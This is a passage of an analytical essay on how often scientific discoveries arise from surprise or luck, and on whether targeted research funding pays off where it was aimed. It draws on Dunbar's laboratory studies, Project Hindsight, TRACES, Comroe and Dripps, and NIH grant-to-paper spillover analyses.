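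### What scientists do with a surprise

Many psychologists would have expected the scientists to ignore these results. *How Scientists Reason* (Baker, 1994) reviews many experiments on confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports one's hypothesis and overlook evidence against it. In the best-known task, people are told that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a rule and try to work it out by proposing other sequences. Many guess "numbers rising by two" and test only sequences of that kind, so they never discover that any rising sequence fits the rule.

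The scientists discussed unexpected findings much more than expected ones. In the four meetings, Dunbar counted 176 exchanges about the 18 unexpected findings and 23 about the 22 expected ones, or about ten per unexpected finding and one per expected finding. Twelve of the 18 unexpected findings led somebody to propose a new hypothesis. These included 8 of the 10 that contradicted what the scientist believed, and 4 of the 8 that fitted the scientist's hypothesis but differed from the prediction in some other way, such as a much larger effect. In the Korean laboratory, 67 of 88 exchanges between members of the group were about unexpected findings.

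The scientists usually first suspected a fault in the method. This was sensible, because laboratory work often fails. *The Cycle of Doubt* (2025), a study of how scientists cope with such failures, notes that preparing samples, synthesising chemicals and operating instruments can all go wrong in unexpected ways. Dunbar's scientists proposed new experiments to avoid the suspected fault. Sometimes they compared the experiment with a similar one that had worked and suggested borrowing a step from it. They looked for a new theory only when several odd results formed a pattern. Dunbar told the conference that he never saw anyone propose a theory based on one unexpected finding.

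Colleagues did much of this work. In the laboratory that studied HIV, one researcher drew 11 conclusions from five sets of findings, and the rest of the group narrowed, extended, replaced or threw out seven of those conclusions. The scientists mostly made comparisons with closely related biology. Dunbar counted 99 analogies across 16 meetings. Only two came from outside biology, and the scientists used both to explain something rather than to form a hypothesis.

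The scientists Dunbar studied were more cautious about following up surprises than the program KEKADA, which pursues every one. Early in a project, they ignored an unexpected result if it contradicted only a minor assumption they had made to get the experiment working, but pursued it if it contradicted a central belief in their field. Late in a project, they pursued both kinds of result.

Scientists who blame the method for a surprising result can also miss a discovery. Baker describes a 1986 experiment in which Michael Gorman told some people that the feedback on their guesses about a rule might contain errors, though it never did. Even though he had instructed them to try to disprove their own ideas, these people were less likely to find the rule, partly because they dismissed contrary results as mistakes and partly because they spent time checking them. Scientists can't avoid this problem,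 because some results in a real laboratory are mistakes.

### Why half of results isn't half of discoveries

Dunbar counted results, and most results are not discoveries, so his figure can't support claims about the share of discoveries that come from serendipity, such as the one Rachel Herbert of the publisher Elsevier reports in Times Higher Education's *How to enhance your chances of serendipitous research discoveries*. She writes that some observers credit serendipity with up to 50% of scientific discoveries, but doesn't say who they are.

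An unexpected finding is any result that differs from the prediction. It may come from a contaminated sample, or it may be an effect in the predicted direction that is larger than expected. The scientists had also designed the experiments that produced these findings. Dunbar said that an unexpected result is "a direct product of the way they have conducted the experiment", unlike a chance event such as a spore drifting onto a plate.

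To get from results to discoveries, we would need two more numbers. Suppose that a share *s* of results is unexpected, that an unexpected result has a chance *a* of leading to a discovery, and that any other result has a chance *b*. Then

share of discoveries that start from a surprise = s × a / (s × a + (1 − s) × b)

If half of all results are unexpected, the share of discoveries that start from a surprise is *a* / (*a* + *b*), where *a* is the fraction of surprises that lead to discoveries and *b* is the same fraction for other results. If *a* is 1% and *b* is 3%, 1,000 results produce 5 discoveries from surprises and 15 from the rest, so 25% of discoveries start from a surprise. If we swap the two rates, the share is 75%. Dunbar measured neither rate. His finding that surprises produced many new hypotheses suggests that *a* could be fairly high, but a new hypothesis may be wrong.

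Shi and Evans (2019), in *Science and Technology Advance through Surprise*, measured surprise without asking what any researcher had predicted. They used millions of papers and patents to model which topics and which cited journals tend to appear together, then scored each new paper by how improbable its combination was. About half of the biomedical papers with the most improbable combinations of both topics and journals were among the most-cited 10% of their year, roughly five times the rate for a random paper. But an improbable combination can be entirely deliberate. Shi and Evans found that the best predictor of a highly cited paper was researchers from one field publishing for an audience in a distant one, which they can choose to do.

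### How a goal can hide a surprise

In *Scientific Reasoning Strategies in a Simulated Molecular Genetics Environment* (1989), Dunbar also tested in the laboratory why some people follow up a surprise and others don't. He gave students a simplified version of a problem whose solution had won Jacques Monod and François Jacob a Nobel Prize. The bacterium *E. coli* makes the enzymes that break down lactose only when lactose is present. Monod and Jacob discovered that regulatory genes inhibit production of the enzymes when lactose is absent.

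Twenty undergraduates at McGill University who didn't know about gene regulation learned to run simulated experiments on a computer, practicing with a gene that switched other genes on. They then had to find out how three new genes, called I, O and P, controlled an enzyme. They could run 120 different experiments by removing genes, varying the amount of lactose and measuring the enzyme.

In this version I and O worked by inhibition and P did nothing. Normal bacteria produced half as much enzyme as the lactose they received. Without the I gene they produced 876 units, and without the O gene 527, however much lactose there was and even if there was none. This was a strong clue, but all 20 students started by looking for a gene that switched the enzyme on. They expected that removing the right gene would stop production, and no experiment gave that result. They reacted in three ways:

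- Six changed the test. They decided that the controlling gene must be the one whose absence gave the *least* enzyme, and settled on P. Each of them had run at least one experiment that contradicted this, and none tried an experiment without lactose.
- Seven went on looking for a combination of missing genes that would stop production, and eventually gave up.
- Seven dropped the search for a switch and set themselves a new goal, to explain why removing I or O produced so much enzyme. Five of them discovered inhibition.

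Nobody else did. The students who succeeded ran no more experiments than the others and took about as long.

The students who changed goals may have done better simply because they were better at the task, not because they changed goals. Dunbar ran a second experiment with 20 more students from the same population. The only change was that P now did switch the enzyme on, so students could achieve their original goal. Nineteen found this out, and 14 discovered that I and O worked by inhibition, compared with 5 in the first experiment. Eleven of the 14 had discovered P's role first. They also finished sooner, averaging 38 minutes instead of 60, although the full mechanism was more complicated. If the change had made no difference, a gap as large as 5 against 14 would occur only about once in 100 tries.

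Dunbar concludes that their goal held back the students in the first experiment more than an inability to reason did. That seems likely, but his change also gave the second group better evidence. Once they knew what P did, they had more reason to look for a different role for I and O. The experiment can't separate the effect of reaching a goal from the effect of solving part of the problem.

The first group had a problem similar to that of Lehman and Stanley's simulated robots, which got stuck in a dead end near the exit of a maze. Dunbar doesn't recommend doing without goals, however. He points out that a goal keeps the number of hypotheses and experiments manageable, though it also makes an established theory harder to overthrow. The students were also in much the same position as scientists early in a project with no central belief at stake, and Dunbar's biologists ignored surprises in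 that situation too.

### Asking the discoverers

Watching laboratories is slow, and few of the results an observer sees will become important. Other researchers have instead picked successful work and asked the people who did it how it came about.

Juan Miguel Campanario read 205 commentaries from *Citation Classics*, a series in which researchers wrote briefly about their own highly cited papers. These commentaries were on papers among the 400 most cited. McCay-Peet and Wells (2017) report that in 17 of them (8.3%), the researchers mentioned that chance or luck had played a part, though only 1–2% used the word "serendipity". Campanario counted accidents that led researchers to something other than their goal, and also accidents that helped them reach it, which are known as pseudo-serendipity.

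Campanario's figure of 8.3% is probably closer to a minimum than to a best estimate. Nobody had asked these authors about luck, so Campanario had to count any who didn't mention an accident as not having had one. Direct questions tend to give higher figures, such as the 17% in the survey that Ross and colleagues list, but the answers depend heavily on the question.

Nagaoka, Igami and colleagues (2011), in *Knowledge Creation Process in Science*, surveyed about 2,100 scientists in Japan and 2,300 in the United States, each about the project behind one paper. About a third of the papers were among the most-cited 1% in their field, and the rest were randomly selected. They asked whether the main result and the research process had gone as the scientists initially expected or planned. Both had for only 11% of the top-cited papers in Japan and 14% in the United States, compared with 17% of the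 randomly selected papers in each country.

So for well over 80% of papers, something departed from the plan. But this includes projects that changed method and still reached exactly the result the researchers wanted. Suppose that 35% of projects produced the expected result, 35% followed the planned process, and the two were unrelated. Only about 12% of projects would then have done both. A departure from the plan also need not involve an accident, since researchers may change their plans because they have learned something.

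Nagaoka and colleagues also asked scientists about their motives. For 75% of the top-cited projects in Japan and 90% in the United States, the scientist rated at least one of two aims as very important: understanding fundamental principles or solving a practical problem. Most of these scientists knew what they were after, but most of their projects still didn't go as planned, so goals and plans need separate questions. The research process was especially uncertain in projects that aimed at fundamental understanding.

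The survey also covered serendipity in Paula Stephan's sense, which is research that answered questions the researchers hadn't originally posed. This was common in both countries, and more so among top-cited papers than ordinary ones. Such research can also answer its original question, so even this measure doesn't show how often research succeeded by luck instead of by design.

Inventors give much lower figures. *The R&D process in the US and Japan* (2009), a study to which Nagaoka also contributed, used a survey of inventors with "triadic" patents, which cover the same invention in the United States, Europe and Japan. In the United States, 11% of inventions were unexpected by-products of a research and development project, compared with only 3.4% in Japan. This category leaves out inventions whose inventors reached their intended goal by a surprising route, as Charles Goodyear did. It also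 leaves out the more than 20% of inventions in each country that didn't come from a research project at all, some of which were among the most valuable. Many of the projects were meant to improve a firm's existing products, where people can often see the steps in advance. American firms ran many more projects to build up their general technology, which may partly explain why their inventors reported more by-products.

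About a quarter of the scientists Nagaoka and colleagues contacted replied, and those with an unusual story to tell may have been more likely to reply. All of these surveys also rely on memory. In interviews after a meeting, Dunbar's biologists rarely remembered the analogies they had used in it, so scientists looking back over several years have probably forgotten many accidents and much of their reasoning.

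### Accidents that papers leave out, and stories that keep them

Written accounts can be biased towards leaving out accidents or towards emphasizing them, and accounts of the same discovery sometimes show both biases. Dieter Braun and Albert Libchaber found that a steep difference in temperature can concentrate DNA a thousandfold in one part of a small vessel, which might help to explain how life began. Their paper gave the impression that they had set out to study this effect, but a journalist who interviewed Braun learned that he had stumbled on it during a different experiment. According to Physics Today's *Pretending to hypothesize* (2012), the accident might have been a distraction in the paper, but the journalist included it in his news story because it added drama.

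The article also describes a study by the philosopher Darrell Rowbottom and the biologist McNeill Alexander of how scientists in biomechanics, the physics of living bodies, present their work. Rowbottom and Alexander took 50 papers from each of two journals and judged whether each one really tested a hypothesis. Of these papers, 58% claimed to test one. About two-thirds of those did, while the rest used, or seemed to use, the hypothesis only to present the work. In one paper, the researchers wrote that they were testing whether feeding affects how butterflies fly, although by their own account they already knew that it did and were really measuring the effect.

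None of the 100 papers was described as plain exploration. Yet when Alexander asked 11 respected researchers in the field to classify their own three best papers, they called 15% "fishing expeditions", or research without a hypothesis. Dunbar counted 30 exploratory findings out of 70. The fields differ, but it seems likely that published papers leave out a lot of the exploration done in the laboratory. One reason may be funding. A colleague told Alexander that he did hypothesis-driven research because a British funding council favoured it. If such omissions are common elsewhere, Krauss's finding that 81% of famous discoveries involved testing a hypothesis may be too high, because he relied mainly on published papers.

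Similarly, when Campanario went back to the original papers behind his 17 lucky cases, he found that only five explained the accident or gave enough hints to reconstruct it. Anyone who had read only the papers would have missed the accident in the other 12.

When scientists talk about their work, the bias can go the other way. Dunbar thinks they like to credit luck because it makes discovery seem egalitarian, as if someone in a small laboratory were as likely to succeed as someone in a rich one. They also enjoy the idea of being inspired, and tend to leave out the hard work. We can't assume these two biases cancel out. The best remedy is records that people made before they knew the result, such as Dunbar's interviews before each meeting, the plans for the Hubble telescope, or grant applications.

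### Does chance favour the prepared mind?

Writers on serendipity have long quoted Louis Pasteur's 1854 remark that chance favours only the prepared mind, but they disagree about what preparation consists of. Some think it means deep experience of a subject, without which nobody could see why an odd fact matters. Others think it means openness, because people with firm views dismiss evidence that doesn't fit. Case histories can't settle this, since anyone who made a lucky discovery looks prepared afterwards.

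Nahm, Murciano-Goroff and colleagues (2023), in *Serendipity in Science*, used a change in how libraries shelved journals as a natural experiment. Most North American research libraries used to shelve journals alphabetically by title, but if the title contained an organisation's name, they shelved the journal under that name. The *Journal of the American Medical Association* was therefore among the As, near titles such as *American Midland Naturalist*. A new cataloguing standard ended this exception, and the journal moved to the Js, near the *Journal of the American Mathematical Society*. Scientists in the 1980s still found most of their reading on the shelves, so a doctor fetching the same journal as before now passed different unfamiliar ones.

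The change was close to random from a scientist's point of view, because it depended on a journal's name, not its subject or quality. Universities made it at different times between 1979 and 1989, so Nahm and colleagues could compare scientists whose libraries had already moved their journals with scientists whose libraries had not. They used about 2.4 million publications by 523,511 scientists at 115 universities.

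After the move, scientists who were more open became more likely to cite newer and less familiar work, and their papers became more innovative compared with those of less open colleagues. Scientists with deeper experience instead relied more on older and familiar references. Nahm and colleagues think this was because the move also made journals harder to find, and experienced scientists could fall back on papers they already had. The papers of more and less experienced scientists did not differ significantly in how innovative they became.

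The study is good evidence that the same accidental exposure helps some people more than others, and that long experience isn't enough to benefit from it. But nobody watched the scientists in the library, so the link between a moved journal and a new idea is inferred from citations. Libraries with less money also tended to make the change later, and research at their universities may have been developing differently anyway.

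The library study's result also applies to one kind of luck, coming across an unfamiliar journal, which a scientist can use only if they are willing to read outside their field. Experience may well matter more for noticing that an antenna is slightly too noisy or that a liver slice is making too much urea, but the study can't test that.

### The shares compared

The table lists the main estimates. The percentages have different denominators, so averaging them would be meaningless.

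| Study | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Dunbar, four meetings in one laboratory | Findings that differed from a prediction or surprised the scientist | 26% of all findings (18 of 70); 45% of those with a prediction (18 of 40) |
| Dunbar, later summary | Unexpected findings in four laboratories | Over 50% |
| *Sources of scientific creativity* | Unexpected findings in one Korean laboratory | 53% (8 of 15) |
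| Nagaoka and colleagues | Papers whose result, research process or both departed from the plan | 86–89% of top-cited papers; 83% of others |
| Campanario, as reported by McCay-Peet and Wells | Authors' commentaries on highly cited papers that mention chance or luck | 8.3% (17 of 205) |
| Survey listed by Ross and colleagues | Serendipitous discoveries, according to over 3,000 researchers | 17% |
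| Krauss, in *Predictable serendipity* | Major discoveries with a reported moment of serendipity | About 17% (one in six) |
| *The R&D process in the US and Japan* | Patented inventions that were unexpected by-products of a research project | 11% in the US; 3.4% in Japan |
| Rowbottom and Alexander, as reported by Physics Today | Researchers' own best papers that had no hypothesis to test | 15% |

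## Whether research pays off where it was aimed

A funder may care less whether a result surprised the scientist than whether the money helped with the problem it was meant for. Americans have argued about this since the Second World War. In *Science, the Endless Frontier* (1945), Vannevar Bush, who had run the US government's wartime research, held that nobody could plan science neatly around social goals. He wrote that discoveries useful to medicine had "often come from remote and unexpected sources", and was certain they would continue to. Harley Kilgore, a Democratic senator from West Virginia, wanted the government to aim research at particular social and economic needs, and to let both political and scientific considerations guide the spending.

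*Unexpectedness in medical research* (Aslan, Yaqub and colleagues, 2024) traces the dispute through the history of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. In 1946, the first head of its grants programme opposed targeting because he thought side investigations often led to more important findings than the research they branched from. During the War on Cancer in the 1970s, NIH spokesmen argued that cancer research also benefited from work on other diseases. Patient groups that lobby for money for their own disease, and members of Congress who set up institutes for particular diseases, assume that research mainly helps with the disease it targets.

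Bush's supporters make two claims. One is that useful results often come from research with no practical aim. The other is that research aimed at one problem often helps with a different one, which economists call a spillover. In the 1960s and 1970s, researchers tested the first claim by tracing the origins of successful technologies. More recently, others have tested the second by looking at what came out of research grants.

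### Twenty weapon systems

In 1965 the US Department of Defense set out to learn whether its research had been worthwhile. For Project Hindsight, teams of its staff examined 20 recent military systems, including the Polaris and Minuteman missiles, a transport aircraft, two naval mines and a night-vision scope. They looked for science and technology that earlier systems of the same kind had lacked, and traced each item to one or more "events", each a new idea together with the work that first tested it. The teams spent about three months on each system, looked only for events since the Second World War, and described 710 in all.

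Sherwin, the defence official who oversaw the project, and Raymond Isenson, the army colonel who directed it, published the main results in 1967. They classed 91% of the events as technology and the rest as science. A recognised defence need had motivated nearly 95% of the events. Only 0.3%, or about two events, came from undirected science, meaning research not aimed at a practical problem.

Isenson's final report, *Project Hindsight* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969), also compares the events with spending. From 1945 to 1963 the department spent about $10 billion on science and technology, while industry and other federal agencies spent about $6 billion. The department paid directly for over 85% of the events, and indirectly for most of the rest, through companies that earned their money from defence contracts. If every dollar had been equally likely to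 help, about 40% of the events would have come from the other $6 billion.

This comparison is better evidence for targeting than a list of successes, because it accounts for how much each side spent. But it shows only that money meant for weapons was more likely to contribute to weapons. The $6 billion may have been just as useful for other purposes. The teams also worked for the department, and presumably found its projects easier to trace than other people's.

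The figure of 0.3% is much weaker evidence against undirected science than it looks. According to Isenson's report, directed basic research took about nine years to go from conception to use in a system, whereas some undirected research took 20 years or more. A count that starts in 1945 and ends in the 1960s would miss most research that slow. Sherwin and Isenson accepted this and said their results did not call into question the value of undirected science over 50 years or more. They thought such science mostly reached engineers as general theory, in handbooks and university courses. Using Newton's laws to design a missile therefore added nothing to the count for undirected science.

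Counting events also gives each one the same weight. The philosopher Karl Kreilkamp, who worked at the National Science Foundation, objected that one of the few events from basic science was the transistor, which changed how people built almost every later weapon. Isenson himself doubted that anyone could have invented the transistor by looking for a smaller, tougher amplifier without knowing the quantum theory of electrons in solids.

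### Five civilian inventions

The National Science Foundation, which pays for a great deal of undirected research, had an obvious interest in a different answer. It commissioned a rival study from a research institute in Chicago. The study, *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968), covered five innovations: the contraceptive pill, the video tape recorder, the electron microscope, the magnetic ceramics that early computers used for memory, and matrix isolation, a way of trapping molecules in a frozen gas to study them.

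The researchers went back as far as the 1850s and sorted the events they found into three classes. "Non-mission" research sought knowledge without special regard for its use. "Mission-oriented" research sought information for a specific application, and "development and application" turned that information into a product. About 70% of the events were non-mission research, and the researchers concluded that all five innovations had originated in such research. For example, they began the history of the magnetic ceramics with work on crystal chemistry in 1895, followed it through telephone engineering and theories of magnetism, and ended with the first commercial use in computers in the early 1950s.

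Each agency thus found that the kind of research it paid for was the kind that mattered. In *Project Hindsight Versus Traces*, Lane (2023) sides with the Department of Defense and accuses the foundation of using "very unscientific studies" to discredit an objective analysis. This seems too generous to Hindsight, which also made choices that favoured its sponsor. But TRACES's method is weaker in some respects. It covers only five innovations, and a separate team classified the events for each, without rules as detailed as Hindsight's.

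### How much the time window explains

The usual explanation for the disagreement is that TRACES looked further back. Going by its own dates, a study that looked back only twenty years from the innovation would have missed 70% of the non-mission events and 38% of the mission-oriented ones.

Suppose there are 100 events, of which 70 are non-mission research and the other 30 have the same spread of dates as mission-oriented research. A study covering only the last 20 years would include 21 of the non-mission events (30% of 70) and about 19 of the others (62% of 30). The non-mission share would fall from 70% to about 53%, or to about 48% with a ten-year window. A shorter window therefore lowers the share, but it can't bring it anywhere near 0.3%.

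Most of the remaining gap probably comes from what the researchers chose to study and how they defined an event:

- Hindsight counted only what was new compared with an earlier system. If the old missile and the new one both depended on the same piece of physics, that physics dropped out of the comparison.
- Its events had to include some test of an idea, which could leave out discoveries that nobody had yet tried to use.
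- The same work could fall into different classes. Hindsight treated the creation of a new material as technology, while TRACES could call it non-mission research if the scientist had no specific use in mind.
- Hindsight mostly studied improvements to established kinds of weapon. TRACES studied devices that were new, and stopped at the point of innovation, so it left out the years of improvement that followed.

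*Where Does Innovation Come From?*, an article in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine's *Special Issue on ISTAS 2018* (2019), uses the last of these differences to argue that both studies may be right. A new device may depend heavily on recent basic science, while improving an existing one mostly takes engineering. The article also defends Hindsight's 20-year window, arguing that a longer one might have added few events because they became scarcer more than about five years before each system was developed. That is a fair point about improvements over an earlier system, but events would also become scarcer if older ones were harder to find or if the earlier system had already used them.

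The US Army later commissioned a smaller version of Hindsight. Lyons, Chait and Long (2006), in *Critical Technology Events in the Development of Selected Army Weapons Systems*, examined the Abrams tank, the Apache helicopter, and the Stinger and Javelin missiles. They identified 134 critical events, including management decisions such as choosing a gas turbine over a diesel engine for the tank. Like the 1960s teams, they compared each system with the one before it, and most of the events they found came late in development.

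They warned against concluding that basic research doesn't matter. If they had traced the tank's infrared sights back far enough, they would have found critical events all the way back to quantum theory in the early twentieth century. Unlike the original Hindsight, they held that basic research had directly supplied the foundations of the weapons, usually well before the programmes began. This judgement is plausible, but their own count mostly left that research out.

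### Heart and lung medicine

Project Hindsight worried medical researchers, because politicians were beginning to draw lessons from it for medicine. In 1966 President Lyndon Johnson said of research that the time had come "to zero in on the targets". Two American doctors, Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps, thought that military research was a poor guide to medical research, and in 1976 they published a tracing study of their own. Grant, Green and Mason (2003), in *From Bedside to Bench*, reconstruct how they did it:

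1. They asked 40 physicians to name the most important recent advances in treating the heart and lungs, and had another 40 to 50 specialists vote on the list. The top ten included heart surgery, drugs for high blood pressure, and the prevention of polio.
2. With the help of 144 consultants, they identified 137 "essential bodies of knowledge" that had to exist before these advances could reach their current state. Open-heart surgery, for example, needed blood typing, anticoagulants and a way to stop and restart the heart.
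3. They examined about 4,000 articles and picked out 529 as key.
4. They classified each key article by whether it was basic research, and by whether it had a clinical aim.

Comroe and Dripps judged that 62% of the key articles were basic research and that 41% were not clinically oriented. They called research basic if the investigator tried to find the mechanism behind an effect, whatever the reason. A doctor who studied how a drug lowers blood pressure in order to find a better drug was therefore doing basic research. People who cite the study usually quote the 62% figure as support for undirected science, but the definition also covers research with a practical aim.

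Basic research often had a clinical aim. Of the key articles, 62% were basic but only 41% lacked a clinical aim, so at least 21% were basic research with a clinical aim. The rule for counting the other 59% as clinically oriented was lenient, since a brief mention of an interest in some disease was enough, though speculation at the end of the article didn't count. Even so, the study gives less support to research without a practical goal than its reputation suggests.

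Comroe and Dripps's method also has serious gaps. Smith (1987), in *Comroe and Dripps revisited*, called their study unscientific. They had not explained how they chose the physicians, how many declined to answer, or how they counted the votes. They set out to defend basic research and also helped decide which articles were important and which were basic. They admitted that many articles didn't fit neatly into one class, and that the analyst's expectations would influence the result.

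Grant and colleagues tried to repeat the study with the intensive care of newborn babies, and gave up when they couldn't define an essential body of knowledge. A strict definition gave the same path for every advance, from a basic discovery through trials in animals and people to clinical use. With a looser one, they couldn't decide how much earlier work to include. For example, doctors had known for some time that giving steroids to women at risk of an early birth helps the baby's lungs mature, but the treatment became standard only after somebody combined the results of earlier trials. The statistical method for combining trials was therefore essential to the advance, and so, presumably, was the mathematics behind it.

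Grant and colleagues turned instead to citations. For each of five advances, they collected papers from 1995 to 1999, found the papers these cited, kept the most-cited 5%, and repeated the process until they had four generations. Only 2% to 21% of the research behind each advance was basic, compared with Comroe and Dripps's 62%. They warn readers not to make too much of this. Doctors may mostly cite other doctors, so keeping only the most-cited papers at each step could lose the basic research early on.

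| Study | What it started from | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Hindsight | 20 military systems | New ideas tested since the Second World War that earlier systems lacked | 0.3% from undirected science |
| TRACES | Five civilian innovations | Research events as far back as the 1850s | About 70% non-mission research |
| Lyons and colleagues | Four Army systems | Advances and decisions that improved on the previous system | Most events came late in development |
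| Comroe and Dripps | Ten advances in heart and lung medicine | Articles they judged essential | 62% basic; 41% with no clinical aim |
| Grant and colleagues | Five advances in the care of newborns | Highly cited papers over four generations | 2–21% basic |

Like Krauss and Harwit, the researchers in the table all worked backwards from success, so they couldn't say how often either kind of research leads nowhere. Working forwards avoids this problem. Times Higher Education's *Key basic research study proves fatally ambiguous* (2003) describes a pilot study that began with 29 papers on diabetes published in 1981 by George Alberti, a professor of medicine at Newcastle. Another 799 papers had cited these, and more than 12,000 had cited those 799. The team counted citations, asked experts to rate the papers, and interviewed leading scientists. The three methods gave different answers, but together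 they suggested that basic research does lead to clinical advances, often through small contributions. The number of papers grows so much within two rounds of citation that it's hard to tell which of the later ones depended on the first.

### From grants to papers

Aslan and colleagues also worked forwards, on a much larger scale. Since 2008, at the request of Congress, the NIH has labelled its grants with categories such as breast cancer, ageing or clinical research. It does not label the resulting papers, so Aslan and colleagues trained a computer program to do so. This let them compare each paper with the grant that paid for it.

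They gave the program the summaries of 90% of the grants, along with the NIH's labels, and kept back 10% to test it. The program turns a summary into a list of word scores. A word scores highly if it is frequent in that summary and rare in others, so "insulin" would count for more than "study". For each category, the program learns how much weight to give each word, and applies the label if the weighted total is high enough. This was the best of 11 versions they tried. One of their measures of accuracy was

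score = labels that both the program and the NIH used / labels that either of them used

If the NIH labelled a grant "cancer" and "breast cancer" and the program added "clinical research", the score would be 2/3. The median score on the test grants was 0.8.

They then applied the program to papers from 90,962 grants that began between 2008 and 2016 and were worth $94.1 billion. This gave them 1,251,826 grant-paper pairs. They called a paper's category "unexpected" if the grant didn't have it. For example, if a grant labeled "cancer" and "genetics" leads to a paper labeled "cancer", "genetics" and "diabetes", one of the paper's three categories, "diabetes", is unexpected.

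Some categories are nearly the same, such as "tobacco" and "tobacco smoke and health", which would create false spillovers. Aslan and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis after merging the 283 categories into 32 groups.

| Measure | Original categories | Merged categories |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with at least one unexpected category | 70% | 58% |
| The same, after allowing for the program's errors | 66% | 55% |
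| Average share of a paper's categories that were unexpected | 40% | 33% |
| The same, after allowing for the program's errors | 35% | 30% |
| Papers with only unexpected categories | 13% | 11% |

Bush's supporters can point out that most papers went beyond the grant's categories, while Kilgore's supporters can point out that 87% of papers shared at least one category with the grant. The figures hardly changed when Aslan and colleagues looked only at highly cited papers, even the top 1%, so there is no sign here that the most influential papers went furthest beyond their grants.

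To check the program, they took 40 grants that targeted diseases and one paper from each, shuffled the summaries, and asked two experts to classify them by a different system, the International Classification of Diseases. They had to drop two pairs. The experts found an unexpected disease in 18 of the 19 remaining pairs where the program had found one, and in 4 of the 19 where it had found none. The two methods therefore agreed on 33 of 38 pairs, or about 87%. This is reassuring, though the sample was small and tested only disease categories. Their correction for errors also relies on how well the program labelled grants, and the program may do worse on papers, which scientists write for a different audience.

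### Targeted calls and unexpected results

The NIH chooses most of its projects from ideas scientists propose, but it also issues calls for research on narrow topics, sometimes because Congress requires it. These calls accounted for 2% of grants in 1985 and over 25% by 2015. If targeting keeps scientists on topic, papers from such grants should have fewer unexpected categories.

Aslan and colleagues found that papers from targeted calls were about 4 percentage points more likely than other papers to have an unexpected category, after allowing for the size of the grant, its starting year, the institute that paid for it and several other factors. The difference fell to about 3 points when they accounted more fully for the type of grant. It remained when they looked only at the NIH's main type of research grant and its equivalents.

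Other signs of a practical aim gave mixed results. Papers from disease-oriented grants had a slightly smaller share of unexpected categories, as Bush would have predicted. Papers from clinical research were a little more likely to have at least one unexpected category, but their average share was slightly lower. These effects are all small, and the study can't show what caused them. The targeted grants did not produce noticeably narrower research, possibly because scientists adapt their proposals to whatever topic has money and then carry on with some of their earlier interests, or because a targeted call draws in people from other fields who bring their own problems.

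### Why a changed category isn't luck

The 70% comes from a program that compares two pieces of text without any information about what the scientist expected, so the figure is not the share of medical research that depends on serendipity. Aslan and colleagues say that a category they call unexpected may not have surprised the investigators or anyone else in the field.

A scientist may have planned the second use from the start and left it out of a short summary. Someone with a grant to study inflammation in arthritis, for example, may know that the results will also apply to heart disease. Scientists also have time to change direction deliberately, since the gap between the grant and the paper averaged 3.4 years.

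Papers funded by more than one grant can also inflate the count of spillovers. The 1,251,826 pairs involve only 715,961 different papers, so the average paper appears with about 1.7 grants. Suppose a team uses a cancer grant and a diabetes grant to study how the two diseases are connected. The paper is labeled with both diseases, so the method would count two spillovers, diabetes for the cancer grant and cancer for the diabetes grant, even though the project went as planned. Nobody has worked out how much this raises the total, but with so many shared papers it could be a good deal.

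The measure also misses lucky findings that stay within a category. If a cancer researcher spills something on a dish of tumour cells and the cells die, the resulting paper is still about cancer. Most of the unexpected findings that Kevin Dunbar recorded in biology laboratories probably would not have changed the paper's subject. Spillovers can also happen without an accident, so the 70% is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the role of luck.

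### From papers to patents and medicines

A paper outside its grant's subject may never be useful, so other economists have traced NIH money through to patents and medicines. Bhaven Sampat, one of Aslan's co-authors, had earlier compared the disease that each NIH institute covers with the papers from its grants, the patents that cite those papers, and the drugs those patents protect. According to Mark McKenna's 2015 review of this work in the online law journal Jotwell, 50–60% of the papers were outside the main disease area, and nearly half of the drugs could be linked to a grant for a different disease.

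The first of these figures is far higher than the 13% of papers that Aslan and colleagues found to have nothing in common with their grants, probably mostly because Sampat used the institute's subject to represent the aim of the grant. Some institutes cover several diseases, and some pay for basic research that isn't about any particular disease. If a cancer institute funds work on cell division, a paper on cell division matches the grant's aim even if it isn't about cancer.

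Sampat also looked at drugs for which NIH-funded researchers held the patents, where the link between grant and drug is closer. About 30% of these drugs went back to basic grants with no disease focus. Of those that went back to a grant for a particular disease, about three-quarters were first approved for that disease and 23% for a different one. These figures cover only projects that led to a drug, and they don't show how researchers found particular medicines.

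Pierre Azoulay and colleagues (2019) estimated how many extra patents private companies obtained because of NIH funding. As Aslan and colleagues report, over half of these patents were outside the disease area of the institute that provided the money. Azoulay's study shares the difficulty in Sampat's of using an institute to represent a grant's aim, but it estimates what the money caused, whereas a citation may only show that a company's lawyers knew about a paper. Danielle Li, Azoulay and Sampat (2017) asked whether basic or applied grants are more often linked to patents. They considered a grant more applied if it focused on a disease, involved patients, or answered a targeted call, and Aslan and colleagues adopted similar measures.

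McKenna cautions that scientists in any of these studies may have described their work as research on a disease because funding was available for it. If so, some results look like lucky spillovers only because the scientists described their aims misleadingly in grant applications. He adds that targeting could narrow research even when it produces many spillovers, since scientists with no assigned topic might have produced a wider range of results.

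### Having a goal and reaching it

Goals can be more or less specific, though these studies often treat a project as either having one or not. Isenson's report identifies four groups of scientific events that many of the weapons relied on: information theory, inertial guidance, rocket engines and propellants, and transistor technology. Most of this research was independent of any particular weapon, but the people who guided it knew in detail what problems designers faced and what existing technology couldn't do. The research could therefore count as free in Bush's sense, because nobody had ordered it for a specific missile, and also as directed in Kilgore's, because its leaders knew what they wanted it for.

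The weapon designers also show that people can reach a goal without foreseeing how. Development of at least three of the systems, including the Lance missile, began after mistaken assurances that all the necessary knowledge already existed. About 41% of the events behind Lance happened after its development had started, because engineers had extrapolated too optimistically from experience. These projects had a clear goal, much of the work involved calculation, and they ended with a working weapon, but they needed research that the designers had not planned.

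In the NIH data, a grant's stated aim does seem to influence the result. Aslan and colleagues found that papers shared at least one category with their own grants 87% of the time. A grant has about six categories out of 283. If a paper also had six, and all categories were equally common, it would share at least one with an unrelated grant only about 12% of the time. The true figure for unrelated pairs must be higher, because some categories are much more common than others. Aslan and colleagues don't give that figure, but it is unlikely to be anywhere near 87%.

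None of this evidence shows how often targeted projects succeed. Nearly 95% of Hindsight's events began with a defence need, but the teams counted only work that had found a use.

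## How new medicines were found

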